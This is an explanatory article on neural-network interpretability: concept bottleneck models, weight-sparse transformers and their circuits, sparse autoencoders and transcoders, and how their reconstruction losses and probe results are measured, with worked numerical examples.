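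An ordinary network doesn't offer this option. Koh and colleagues tried to read the concepts from an ordinary network's activations with linear probes, but the probes got 9.3% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe would only read a concept, and it is unclear how to change that concept inside the network without changing others.

The best training method depends on whether anyone will correct the model's concepts. On the X-rays, independent training gave slightly worse predictions than the other two methods when nobody intervened, but the best predictions once all ten concepts were corrected, because its f had learned from true concepts. Giving the true concepts to a joint model with a very low λ slightly increased its error, because f was using the ten units for something other than the concepts they were named after.

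Much of a concept bottleneck model also remains unreadable. Nobody can follow how g finds a bone spur in the pixels. In the X-ray models, f was a small three-layer neural network, so a doctor could see the ten scores and experiment with them but could not read how f combined them. When Koh and colleagues used a linear f instead, the predictions were about as good, but correcting the scores helped less, and the researchers could not explain why.

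### What a list of concepts leaves out

A short list of concepts limits how many answers a network can give. Seven yes-or-no concepts have 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns, and f gives one answer per pattern, so at least 72 of the 200 bird species can never be the answer. If all species are equally common, accuracy can't exceed 64%. This is an approximation gap, so more data can't close it. An eighth concept allows 256 patterns, but that is enough only if every species has its own pattern. f still can't distinguish two species that differ only in a marking that isn't on the list.

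The 112 concepts in the bird experiment allow far more patterns than are needed to tell 200 species apart. However, g gets 3.4% of the concepts wrong, an average of almost four per photograph, and f receives only those predicted concepts as input.

A network can get around these limits through leakage, where its concept scores carry extra information. The limit of 128 patterns applies only if f receives a yes or no for each concept, but it usually receives a number. Suppose two species both have black wings, and g learns to give one a score of 0.95 for "black wings" and the other 0.85. A person would read both scores as "yes", but f can use the difference to tell the species apart. If each of the seven scores had ten distinguishable values, there would be ten million patterns instead of 128.

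Leakage restores accuracy but makes the explanation less faithful. The concept scores suggest that the network recognised the bird by its black wings, when the decisive information was something else about the picture that altered the black-wings score. The usual check on concepts can miss this, because it counts both 0.95 and 0.85 as correct. The joint bottleneck had the lowest concept error of the three bird models, at 3.1%, yet corrections helped it less than they helped the independent one. Koh and colleagues suspected that this was partly because of how they entered the corrections. When they changed the design to make corrections easier to enter, corrections worked better, but the error without them rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. Leakage might explain part of the joint model's advantage in accuracy, although they did not measure it.

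One remedy is to round every score to yes or no before f receives it. According to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), this prevents leakage but makes predictions worse. Another is to treat each score as a probability. If the score for black wings is 0.8, the computer draws many sets of yes-or-no answers, about 80% of which have "yes" for black wings, then runs f on each set and averages the results. The uncertainty about the wings still affects the prediction, even though f receives only yes-or-no answers.

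Koh and colleagues also discuss giving f the image along with the concepts, in case the list of concepts is incomplete. This could recover the lost accuracy, but f might then base its prediction partly on the wings in the image, and correcting the "black wings" score would no longer remove their influence.

Concept bottlenecks therefore suit tasks like arthritis grading, where doctors have already agreed on a list of concepts that largely determines the answer. Someone still has to label the training cases, but Koh and colleagues point out that asking a doctor for a few more labels on existing X-rays may be cheaper than recruiting more patients.

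A concept layer is much harder to design for a language model, because the next word can depend on grammar, topic, tone, facts about the world and names mentioned pages earlier. The layer would need a concept for each of these, and a missing concept would either make the predictions worse or make leakage more likely. Researchers can avoid listing concepts by constraining the network's structure instead and working out afterwards what its parts mean.

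### From sparse activations to sparse weights

In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic made an early attempt of this kind by replacing the fixed function that each unit applies to its input with one they called a softmax linear unit. It multiplies a unit's input x by the unit's share of the layer's total, which is eˣ divided by the sum of eˣ over all units in the layer. If one unit in a layer of four has an input of 4 and the others have 0, its share is 95% and its output is 3.8. If all four have an input of 1, each has a share of 25% and an output of 0.25. A concept stored in one unit therefore passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over several units is weakened, which favors storing each concept in a single unit during training.

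Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) summarise the result in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. More units responded to a single understandable concept, and the model was no worse at predicting text. But each unit could still have thousands of connections to others, so someone who understood the units might still be unable to follow the model's calculation.

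In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI removed most of the connections from small transformers. Transformers are the type of network behind most modern language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called channels, for each token in the text. Attention steps copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, while other steps work on one token at a time. Every step reads from the channels and adds its results back to them.

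The researchers forced nearly all of the model's weights to zero, so that most connections have no effect. After each training update, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started by keeping all the weights and gradually reduced the number kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also limited the activations, but less severely, allowing about one in four to be active.

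### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds text or a set of items, because the two need different commands.

For each task, a program searches for the circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task without the rest. It gives every unit and channel an on–off switch, then learns which switches to turn off by balancing errors on the task against the number left on. Turning a part off fixes its activation at its average value, so it can no longer respond to the text. The target is a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

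The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted Python code equally well. When the researchers switched off only the circuit for a task, the model did much worse on that task.

The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes, which are units or channels, and nine connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes how it works:

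1. When the model reads an opening quotation mark, two units in an early step respond. One is positive for any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the quoted text, an attention step uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark, ignoring the tokens in between, and copies the second unit's signal forward.
3. If the copied signal is positive, the model predicts a double mark. If it is negative, the model predicts a single one.

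A programmer might solve the problem the same way. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a person could plausibly check the ones this task doesn't use.

Reading a circuit can also reveal a fault. A second circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would therefore make the model close one bracket when it should close two, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that studying sparse networks can teach people something about ordinary ones.

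The researchers studied three of the 20 tasks in this detail and spent about a day on each circuit. These are favourable cases, because the researchers chose tasks that looked simple. Even so, they could only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type. They also warn that circuits for more complex behaviour would be extremely large, and that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

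### Whether the circuits and weights mean what they seem to

A small circuit that does the task might still not be the one the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with short English sentences. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But the search could also find circuits for abilities the model had no reason to have. Drori searched for a circuit that does a nonsense task, outputting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, and found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about ten nodes.

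In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits with only sentences that had one man and one woman, where a circuit can also get the right answer by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right word an average probability of 81%, so it could not have been relying on that shortcut. Many of the circuits gave the right word a probability close to zero in these cases.

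Drori blames the search method rather than the sparse training. The experiments also used a harsher version of the search, which sets the unwanted parts to zero instead of to their average. Using the average might have been more faithful, but it needed around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would fail a stricter test, in which the unwanted parts take values from other, random texts. So the smallest circuit isn't necessarily the best explanation, and the sixteenfold difference in size might change with a stricter search.

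Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided this problem by studying single weights instead of circuits. They delete one weight and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then proposes a simple rule describing those places, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". They test the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, which must undo at least 75% of the damage. Restoring the weight everywhere else must undo no more than 25%. The rule also can't apply to more than half of the text, which excludes rules too broad to explain anything.

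They then repeated the test on ten new portions of text and counted only the weights that passed reliably:

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 0.4% |

The sparse models are clearly easier to understand by this measure, but only about 15% of the working weights in the best of them have a reliable rule. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31%, and its conclusion that most weights have an explanation counts all the weights that are zero. The true share could be higher, because the rules can only refer to nearby tokens. A weight that responds to something more abstract, such as whether a phrase describes a person, would be counted as having no reliable rule. Even a perfect rule would only show when a weight matters, without explaining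 what it does.

### Why wider models help and what they cost

For a model of fixed size, Gao and colleagues found the trade-off that the DARPA chart predicts. Setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller and the predictions of Python code worse. Adding units and channels while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrank the circuits and improved the predictions.

Suppose a model has one million nonzero weights and 10,000 units, an average of 100 weights per unit. With 100,000 units and the same number of nonzero weights, the average falls to ten. Each unit then does fewer things, so it is easier to understand. Predictions can also improve, because the same million connections can be arranged in many more ways. Any arrangement that fits in the narrow model also fits in the wide one, so the best wide model predicts at least as well as the best narrow one.

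But the extra width requires a lot of computation. A layer that is ten times wider can have a matrix with a hundred times as many entries, and the computer has to process most of them even though nearly all are zero. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. If a dense model costs $1 million to train, a sparse one that predicts equally well might cost $100 million to $1 billion.

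In principle a computer could skip the zeros, but modern chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, the part that does this can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Scattered nonzero weights don't form dense blocks, so they lose most of that speed advantage. During training, the computer also calculates updates for every weight, because one that is zero now might be useful later.

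Gao and colleagues think better software would help, but they don't think even chips designed for sparse models could make them as efficient as dense ones. They also had not managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. In an online note, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the inefficiency "a terrible cost" and says he accepts the drawback of having to train a new model because the circuits are so clean.

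### Bridges to ordinary models

If companies will go on using dense models, a sparse model might still help to explain them. Gao and colleagues tried to link the two with "bridges", which translate between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse one. Each bridge has a part that translates in each direction, and there is one before every step of the calculation. (A bridge works much like a sparse autoencoder, except that its latents are the channels of another working model.)

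The researchers start with a trained dense model and train the sparse model and the bridges together. The bridges have to translate accurately between the two models, and the predictions have to stay close to the dense model's when a calculation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other.

Researchers tested whether a change to a sparse model could be carried over to a dense one, using two small models and the task of closing a quotation with the matching mark. They gave the dense model text that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the channel for the type of mark from "double" to "single", then translated the change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to predict a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a smaller effect.

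This is evidence that the channel in the sparse model corresponds to something in the dense one. It doesn't show that the dense model closes quotations by the same steps. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. They suggest training a bridged sparse model on one narrow subject, such as deception, because explaining everything a leading model does would take too many resources. They also hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for patterns that reappear in larger systems.

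### Cheaper ways to make a network sparse

Some researchers now start from a trained dense model instead of training a sparse one from scratch. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, removed connections only from the attention steps, where one token receives information from another. They continued training existing models to use as few of these connections as possible while keeping the next-token loss below a fixed limit. The pressure to remove connections increases when the loss is below the limit and eases when it is above.

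With this method, OLMo, a model with seven billion weights, used 0.44% of its attention connections, and the much smaller GPT-2 used 0.22%. The circuits for some tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections than before. For OLMo, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which takes far less computation than retraining all seven billion.

Draye and colleagues say that this doesn't sacrifice performance, but they allowed the loss to rise slightly, from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo and from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2. With an increase of 0.04, a token that the model used to give a probability of 50% typically gets about 48%. That is a small decline for such a large reduction in connections. However, the method leaves the rest of the network dense, so it makes it easier to see where information goes but not what happens to it there.

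Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, don't retrain the model at all in the simplest version of their method. They replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse ones,

W ≈ AB,

which puts a new layer of units between the inputs and the outputs. Suppose W connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs, which takes a million weights. With 1,000 units in between, each connected to 50 inputs and 50 outputs, A and B have only 100,000 nonzero weights between them. Researchers can switch each of these units on and off to look for circuits, as Gao and colleagues did.

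Yan and colleagues fit A and B so that their outputs match those of W on a sample of text. They report that this took less than 1% of the data that rival methods needed for an equally good replacement, and that the resulting circuits usually had fewer connections. They replaced single matrices in models with up to 27 billion weights. They also replaced all 48 weight matrices, including those for attention, in the smallest GPT-2, but there the small errors added up, and they had to train the remaining weights further to correct them.

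The developers made these measurements themselves, and the saving comes with a loss of fidelity. In Gao and colleagues' work, people read the weights of the same sparse model that makes the predictions. A and B only approximate W, so a circuit that researchers find in them describes the original model only to the extent that the replacement works the same way.

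## How sparse autoencoders extract features and what is lost in reconstruction

Yan and colleagues simplified a network's weights, whereas a sparse autoencoder leaves the weights unchanged and works on the activations, the thousands of numbers a language model computes for each token. The autoencoder is trained to rewrite these numbers as a short list of active concepts.

### Why single units are hard to read

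A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers can't simply label the units one at a time. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by letting them overlap. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypotheses that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that networks exploit the room in high-dimensional spaces for far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions. Concepts stored along such directions interfere with each other only slightly.

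Suppose a layer has only two units and has to store three concepts. It can space their directions evenly, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

| Concept in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | 1 | 0 |
| Korean text | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Web request | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 has the same value for Korean text and for a web request, so that unit alone can't distinguish them. The two units together identify all three concepts. This works as long as the concepts rarely appear at the same time, because their patterns add up when they do. That condition usually holds, since most concepts are absent from most texts.

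### How an autoencoder separates the concepts

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns the activations x into a strength for each latent, and the decoder turns those strengths back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent has its own direction, stored in W₂, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by that latent's strength.

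Suppose the autoencoder for the two-unit layer has three latents with the directions in the table, and the offsets b₁ and b₂ are zero. The activations for a citation are (1, 0). For each direction, the encoder multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so only the citation latent is active. The decoder multiplies that latent's direction by 1, which reproduces (1, 0) exactly.

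The reconstruction is less accurate when a citation and Korean text appear together. The activations are then (0.5, 0.87), and the encoder outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The two correct latents are active, but at half their proper strength. The decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), which leaves a squared error of 0.25.

In practice nobody knows the directions in advance, so training has to find them. The standard method minimises

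squared error + λ × sum of the latent strengths.

The second term is the L1 penalty. Without it, an autoencoder could rebuild the activations from many latents at once, even if no individual latent represented anything. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

The L1 penalty also makes the autoencoder represent every concept it finds as weaker than it is, an effect called shrinkage. If λ is 0.1, reconstructing the citation perfectly gives a loss of 0 + 0.1 = 0.1. Lowering the latent's strength to 0.95 reduces the loss to 0.0025 + 0.095 = 0.0975, so training moves toward the less accurate reconstruction.

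*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from OpenAI, avoids shrinkage with a design called TopK. TopK keeps the k strongest latents for each token, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty, so training only has to reduce the squared error. Researchers can also set the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. With the same number of active latents, TopK reconstructed activations more accurately than the standard method. But it gives every token the same number of latents, so with k = 1, the two-unit example would lose one of the two concepts whenever both were present.

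Some latents stop activating on any text during training. Ordinary training adjusts a latent only when it is active, so these "dead" latents rarely recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die if nothing was done to prevent it. To address this, they started training with each latent's encoder weights matching its decoder direction, and they added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones leave out.

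### The two large autoencoders of 2024

Until 2024, researchers had mostly tried the method on small models and did not know whether it would work on a commercial one. Two companies then reported, within weeks of each other, that it did.

Anthropic published first, in May. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model at the time. The largest had 34 million latents, but 65% were dead, which left about 12 million. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

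OpenAI followed in June with an autoencoder of 16 million latents for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens. It was half the size of Anthropic's but had more working latents, because only 7% were dead. OpenAI placed it five-sixths of the way through the model.

An autoencoder's latents are numbered but not named. To label one, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and look for something they share. Latent 31,164,353 in Anthropic's largest autoencoder was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although Anthropic had trained the autoencoder only on text. One of OpenAI's latents responded to statements that people or things are flawed.

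Nobody can label millions of latents by hand, so researchers use language models to write and check the labels. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 examples per latent on how well they matched its proposed label. Nearly all of the bridge latent's strongest activations matched, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. The researchers had chosen this and three other latents because their meanings looked simple, so the ratings don't represent all the latents.

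A label that is too broad can also pass a check like this. Gao and colleagues describe a unit from earlier work that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word *stop*" fits every text on which the unit is active, and it scored well. But it wrongly implies that the unit also responds to "bus stop". A good check must therefore include texts that fit the label but on which the unit is inactive.

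Many latents had no good label. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reports that many activated with no clear pattern, or on texts unrelated to the concept they usually seemed to represent.

### Reading the latents or running the model on them

The simplest way to use a trained autoencoder is to give it a copy of the language model's activations and see which latents are active. The model still computes with the original activations, so its predictions don't change, but it may be using information that the latents leave out. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the latents left out up to 35% of the variation in the activations.

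Researchers can also replace x with its reconstruction x̂ partway through the model's calculation, and the later steps then lose whatever the latents missed. With this change, the model resembles a concept bottleneck model, except that the concepts are learned in training rather than chosen beforehand.

A third option is to run the model on the reconstruction with the difference, x − x̂, added back. The predictions are then identical to the original model's, because the sum equals the original activations. But the difference is an unexplained list of numbers, so engineers who keep it to avoid losing predictive performance have only an incomplete explanation.

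### How 98.2% can mean a tenth of the computing power

Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the reconstruction from their 16-million-latent autoencoder, and its next-token loss was as high as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Yet the same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the metric that earlier papers had used.

The usual score compares the reconstruction with the crudest possible replacement, which is to set all the activations to zero. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the formula:

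loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with the activations set to zero, and 2.18 with the activations replaced by their reconstruction. The score is then (12.0 − 2.18) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 98.2%.

To turn the same loss into computing power, we need to know how quickly a model improves when its developers spend more on training. Suppose the loss is proportional to C^(−0.037), where C is the computing power used. Cutting C to a tenth multiplies the loss by 10^0.037, or about 1.09, which raises it from 2.0 to 2.18. So both figures can describe the same autoencoder. These losses are illustrative, not OpenAI's own, but they show how little the usual score changes when the model gets much worse:

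| Loss with the reconstruction | Loss recovered | Computing power needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.02 | 99.8% | 76% |
| 2.05 | 99.5% | 51% |
| 2.18 | 98.2% | 10% |
| 2.50 | 95.0% | 0.2% |

The usual score is so high because zeroing the activations destroys nearly all the information the model has computed about the text. Almost any reconstruction is much better than zeroing. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can get a high score even if it explains the model's behaviour very poorly.

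Loss falls slowly as computing power rises, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost nine-tenths of its ability. In the example, a token that the original model gave a probability of 50% would typically get about 42% from the model running on the reconstruction. But these figures are based on an average, and performance could drop more on rare or difficult texts.

The experiment was also an easy test. OpenAI replaced the activations at only one point in the model, so the rest of it ran normally and remained unexplained. The passages were only 64 tokens long, which Gao and colleagues think may be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

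Even the 10% figure counts latents that nobody understands, so Gao and colleagues tried a stricter test on GPT-2. They described each latent using simple patterns of tokens, predicted its strength from those patterns, and ran the model on the predictions. This captured more of GPT-2 than an account based only on pairs of neighbouring tokens, which is a low standard. The patterns were too simple to describe anything abstract, so better explanations might capture more.

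### Whether larger autoencoders can remove the loss

Larger autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately. Both companies found that the improvement follows a scaling law, so they could predict from small runs how well a large one would do. But Gao and colleagues found that the law fit their results much better with a constant term for the error that remains however many latents they add.

For a GPT-4 autoencoder with n latents, of which k are active at a time, they estimated that

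error = e^(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + e^(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The error is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The first part shrinks as n grows, and the second part is the floor. With 32 or 128 active latents, the formula gives these errors:

| Latents | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
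| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 18% |

The last two rows go far beyond the sizes that OpenAI tested, so they are only a guide. Allowing more active latents lowers the error but gives people more to read for each token.

Gao and colleagues had not expected the reconstruction error to have a floor. They suggest that some of the activations may be noise, or may have a structure that a sum of a few directions can't represent. If what is lost is mostly noise, the model may not depend on it and an explanation can leave it out, but if it is structure, this method can't capture part of the model's calculation.

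Adding latents also requires more computing power. Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed grows roughly in proportion to n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, and the computation per token also grows with n. Doubling the number of latents therefore takes about three times as much computing power. Going from 16 million to one billion would take over 900 times as much if this pattern held, but the researchers expect it to change at some size.

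Reconstruction gets harder as language models grow. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on a series of models built in the same way as GPT-4. With the number of active latents fixed, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly. OpenAI wrote that fully mapping the concepts in the most capable models might take billions or trillions of features.

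### Later autoencoder designs

Since 2024, researchers have changed how autoencoders choose their latents and the objective used to train them. One popular design, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, a strength of 0.2 becomes zero and a strength of 0.5 stays at 0.5. This avoids shrinkage, and unlike TopK it lets a complicated token use more latents than a simple one. The training penalty is λ times the number of active latents. A small change in a threshold usually leaves that number the same, so ordinary gradient descent can't use the penalty to adjust the thresholds, and researchers use an approximate gradient instead.

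He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU autoencoders on every layer of two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In the smaller model, the harm from replacing activations with their reconstructions was small in the first two layers, grew sharply in the next few and then gradually declined. Replacing the output of an attention step tended to do more harm than replacing that of other steps. A result from one layer, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4, may therefore be quite different from the result a few layers earlier.

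He and colleagues also compared autoencoders with about 80 and about 160 active latents. The larger number hardly changed the share of variation explained, but it generally improved the model's predictions.

Large autoencoders can have a problem called absorption. Suppose one latent stands for Korean text and another for Korean addresses. On an address, the autoencoder can activate only the narrower latent, which leaves one fewer active. The general latent then doesn't activate on some Korean text, so its label is misleading. Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to prevent this. During training, the first few latents have to reconstruct the activations by themselves, then a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on. The first group can't use the narrow latents in later groups, so it has to keep the general concepts. These extra requirements usually make the full reconstruction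 slightly less accurate.

Another design is meant to control which information the reconstruction loses. Suppose a lender's model stores an applicant's income in one direction of its activations and her debts in another. One reconstruction might distort the income, and another might distort the debts by the same amount. Their squared errors would be equal, but a lender who wants to check how the model treats debts could use only the first. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that reconstructions with equal error and equal sparsity can preserve different information. It adds a second training loss that measures how much the predictions of linear probes change when researchers refit the probes on the reconstruction.

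In three pairs of training runs on GPT-2, the extra loss reduced this change by about 11% without increasing the reconstruction error, but it made each training step about 21% slower. For about a third of randomly chosen targets, the new design did no better or did worse. When GPT-2 ran on the new reconstructions, it also did worse on a standard test of working out which of two people a sentence refers to. So the model can't always use a reconstruction that keeps more information for probes to find.

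### Replacing more than one step

An autoencoder shows which concepts are active at one point in a model, but not how the model gets from one set of concepts to the next. A transcoder approximates one of the model's MLPs, the steps that process each token separately. It takes the MLP's input and predicts its output through a small number of active latents. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs.

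In *Circuit Tracing*, researchers at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder to build a "replacement model". The transcoder's latents replace all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model, so the researchers can trace how one latent activates another on the way to an answer. The replacement model keeps the original attention steps.

Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes a full replacement model, which uses only the transcoder's output, from a local one, which adds back the transcoder's error at every layer for the text being studied. Barez and colleagues report that the full replacement model gives the same top prediction as the original model on only about half of prompts, while the local one matches the original exactly. Adding back the error guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the latents are right.

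The replacement score estimates how much of a local replacement model is explained. It is the share of influence that flows through the latents rather than through the added errors. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. For GPT-2's answer to the simple prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', the score was 0.77, so nearly a quarter of the influence came through the errors, which are unexplained.

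Errors also build up when researchers replace several layers in a row, as Yan and colleagues found with weight matrices. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tests this on an image classifier. The model did almost as well as before when transcoders replaced only its last few MLPs, but worse when they replaced the MLPs in every layer for every part of the image.

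Transcoders may not be the best replacement for MLPs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active units of each MLP and set the others to zero. This worked badly until they trained a simple linear correction for the output of the remaining units. With the correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than they did with transcoders, although the transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

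Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that single units are easier to interpret than is commonly thought. The texts that activated a unit most strongly had about as much in common as those for a transcoder latent, and unrelated meanings appeared mainly at weaker activations. Transcoders were much better at capturing very specific patterns. They had a latent for about three-quarters of 1,500 two-word phrases, while single units matched almost none.

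### The newest measurements

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) replaced the activations at one middle layer in each of nine language models with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and next-token loss rose by about 0.08 to 0.24. A token that originally had a probability of 50% would typically drop to between 46% and 39%. On the illustrative curve used for GPT-4, increases of this size are equivalent to training with between a third and a twentieth of the computing power.

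We can't tell from these figures whether autoencoders have improved since 2024. Delisle and Tan used small ones, with four latents for every number in the activations, and trained them on five million tokens, compared with OpenAI's 40 billion. Larger autoencoders on the same models would probably do less harm.

They also found that the share of variation explained can be almost meaningless. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variation, but nearly all of the variation in that model lies along a single direction. Outside that direction, the autoencoders failed to rebuild 33% of it. The main direction dominates because of a few extremely large values that appear on certain tokens, often the first, and have little to do with what the text says. If 999 of 1,000 units of variation lie along this direction, an autoencoder that rebuilds those perfectly but only two-thirds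 of the last unit has explained 99.97% of the total.

This affects some published autoencoders more than others. In Google's Gemma Scope 2, the typical error outside the main direction is about twice the overall error. The two errors are nearly equal in the original Gemma Scope and in OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2. In OpenAI's case, this is because it rescales the activations first.

Delisle and Tan propose removing the main direction from the activations before the autoencoder processes them and adding it back afterwards. This reduced the harm to the models' predictions by up to 44%. It also made some latents' labels more accurate. To measure this, they had one language model write a label describing each latent and another use the label to predict where the latent would be active. For the 100 most important latents in Pythia-1.4B, the AUC of these predictions rose from 0.55, close to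 guessing, to 0.73. The scores fell on two of the eight models they tested.

The change helped Qwen-2.5-7B most because its main direction is so dominant, but the autoencoder still failed to reconstruct about 22% of the variation in the other directions. In the other models, this error fell by less than 5%.

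## Whether extracted features match ordinary methods on practical tasks

Reconstruction error measures how much of the activations a sparse autoencoder loses, but a particular task may not need the missing part. If a bank is identifying customer complaints, it doesn't matter that the autoencoder represents chemical terms badly. A practical test is to do the same task with the readable latents and with the raw activations, then compare the results. If feature extraction removed the trade-off, the latents would do as well as the raw activations.

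With few training examples, a probe that uses only 16 latents might even classify new texts more accurately than one that uses thousands of raw activations, provided those 16 represent the right concepts. The smaller probe has less room to fit accidental patterns. Any advantage wouldn't come from extra information, because the encoder computes the latents from the activations.

### Classifying text with latents

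In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a tweet is happy or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They ran each text through Google's Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activations at the last token. For the SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on their strengths. The ordinary methods used the raw activations and included logistic regression, boosted trees and a small neural network.

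The researchers then asked whether a team would benefit from having SAE probes as an extra option. The team tries every method and keeps the one that scores best on validation data, which are examples set aside for choosing between methods. Adding an option can lower the final test score. If the SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation data and the best other method scores 0.90, the team picks the SAE probe, even if it then scores 0.88 on the test data and the other method would have scored 0.89.

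With up to 1,024 training examples per task, SAE probes won the validation round on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them would have slightly lowered the average AUC. This setting was the easiest for the competing methods, so Kantamneni and colleagues made the data worse in ways they expected to favour the latents. They cut the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive cases from 5% to 95%. SAE probes won the validation round more often, on up to 40 tasks, but including them still brought no meaningful average gain. The team also reversed up to half of the training labels. Because wrong labels spoil the validation data too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe again had no advantage.

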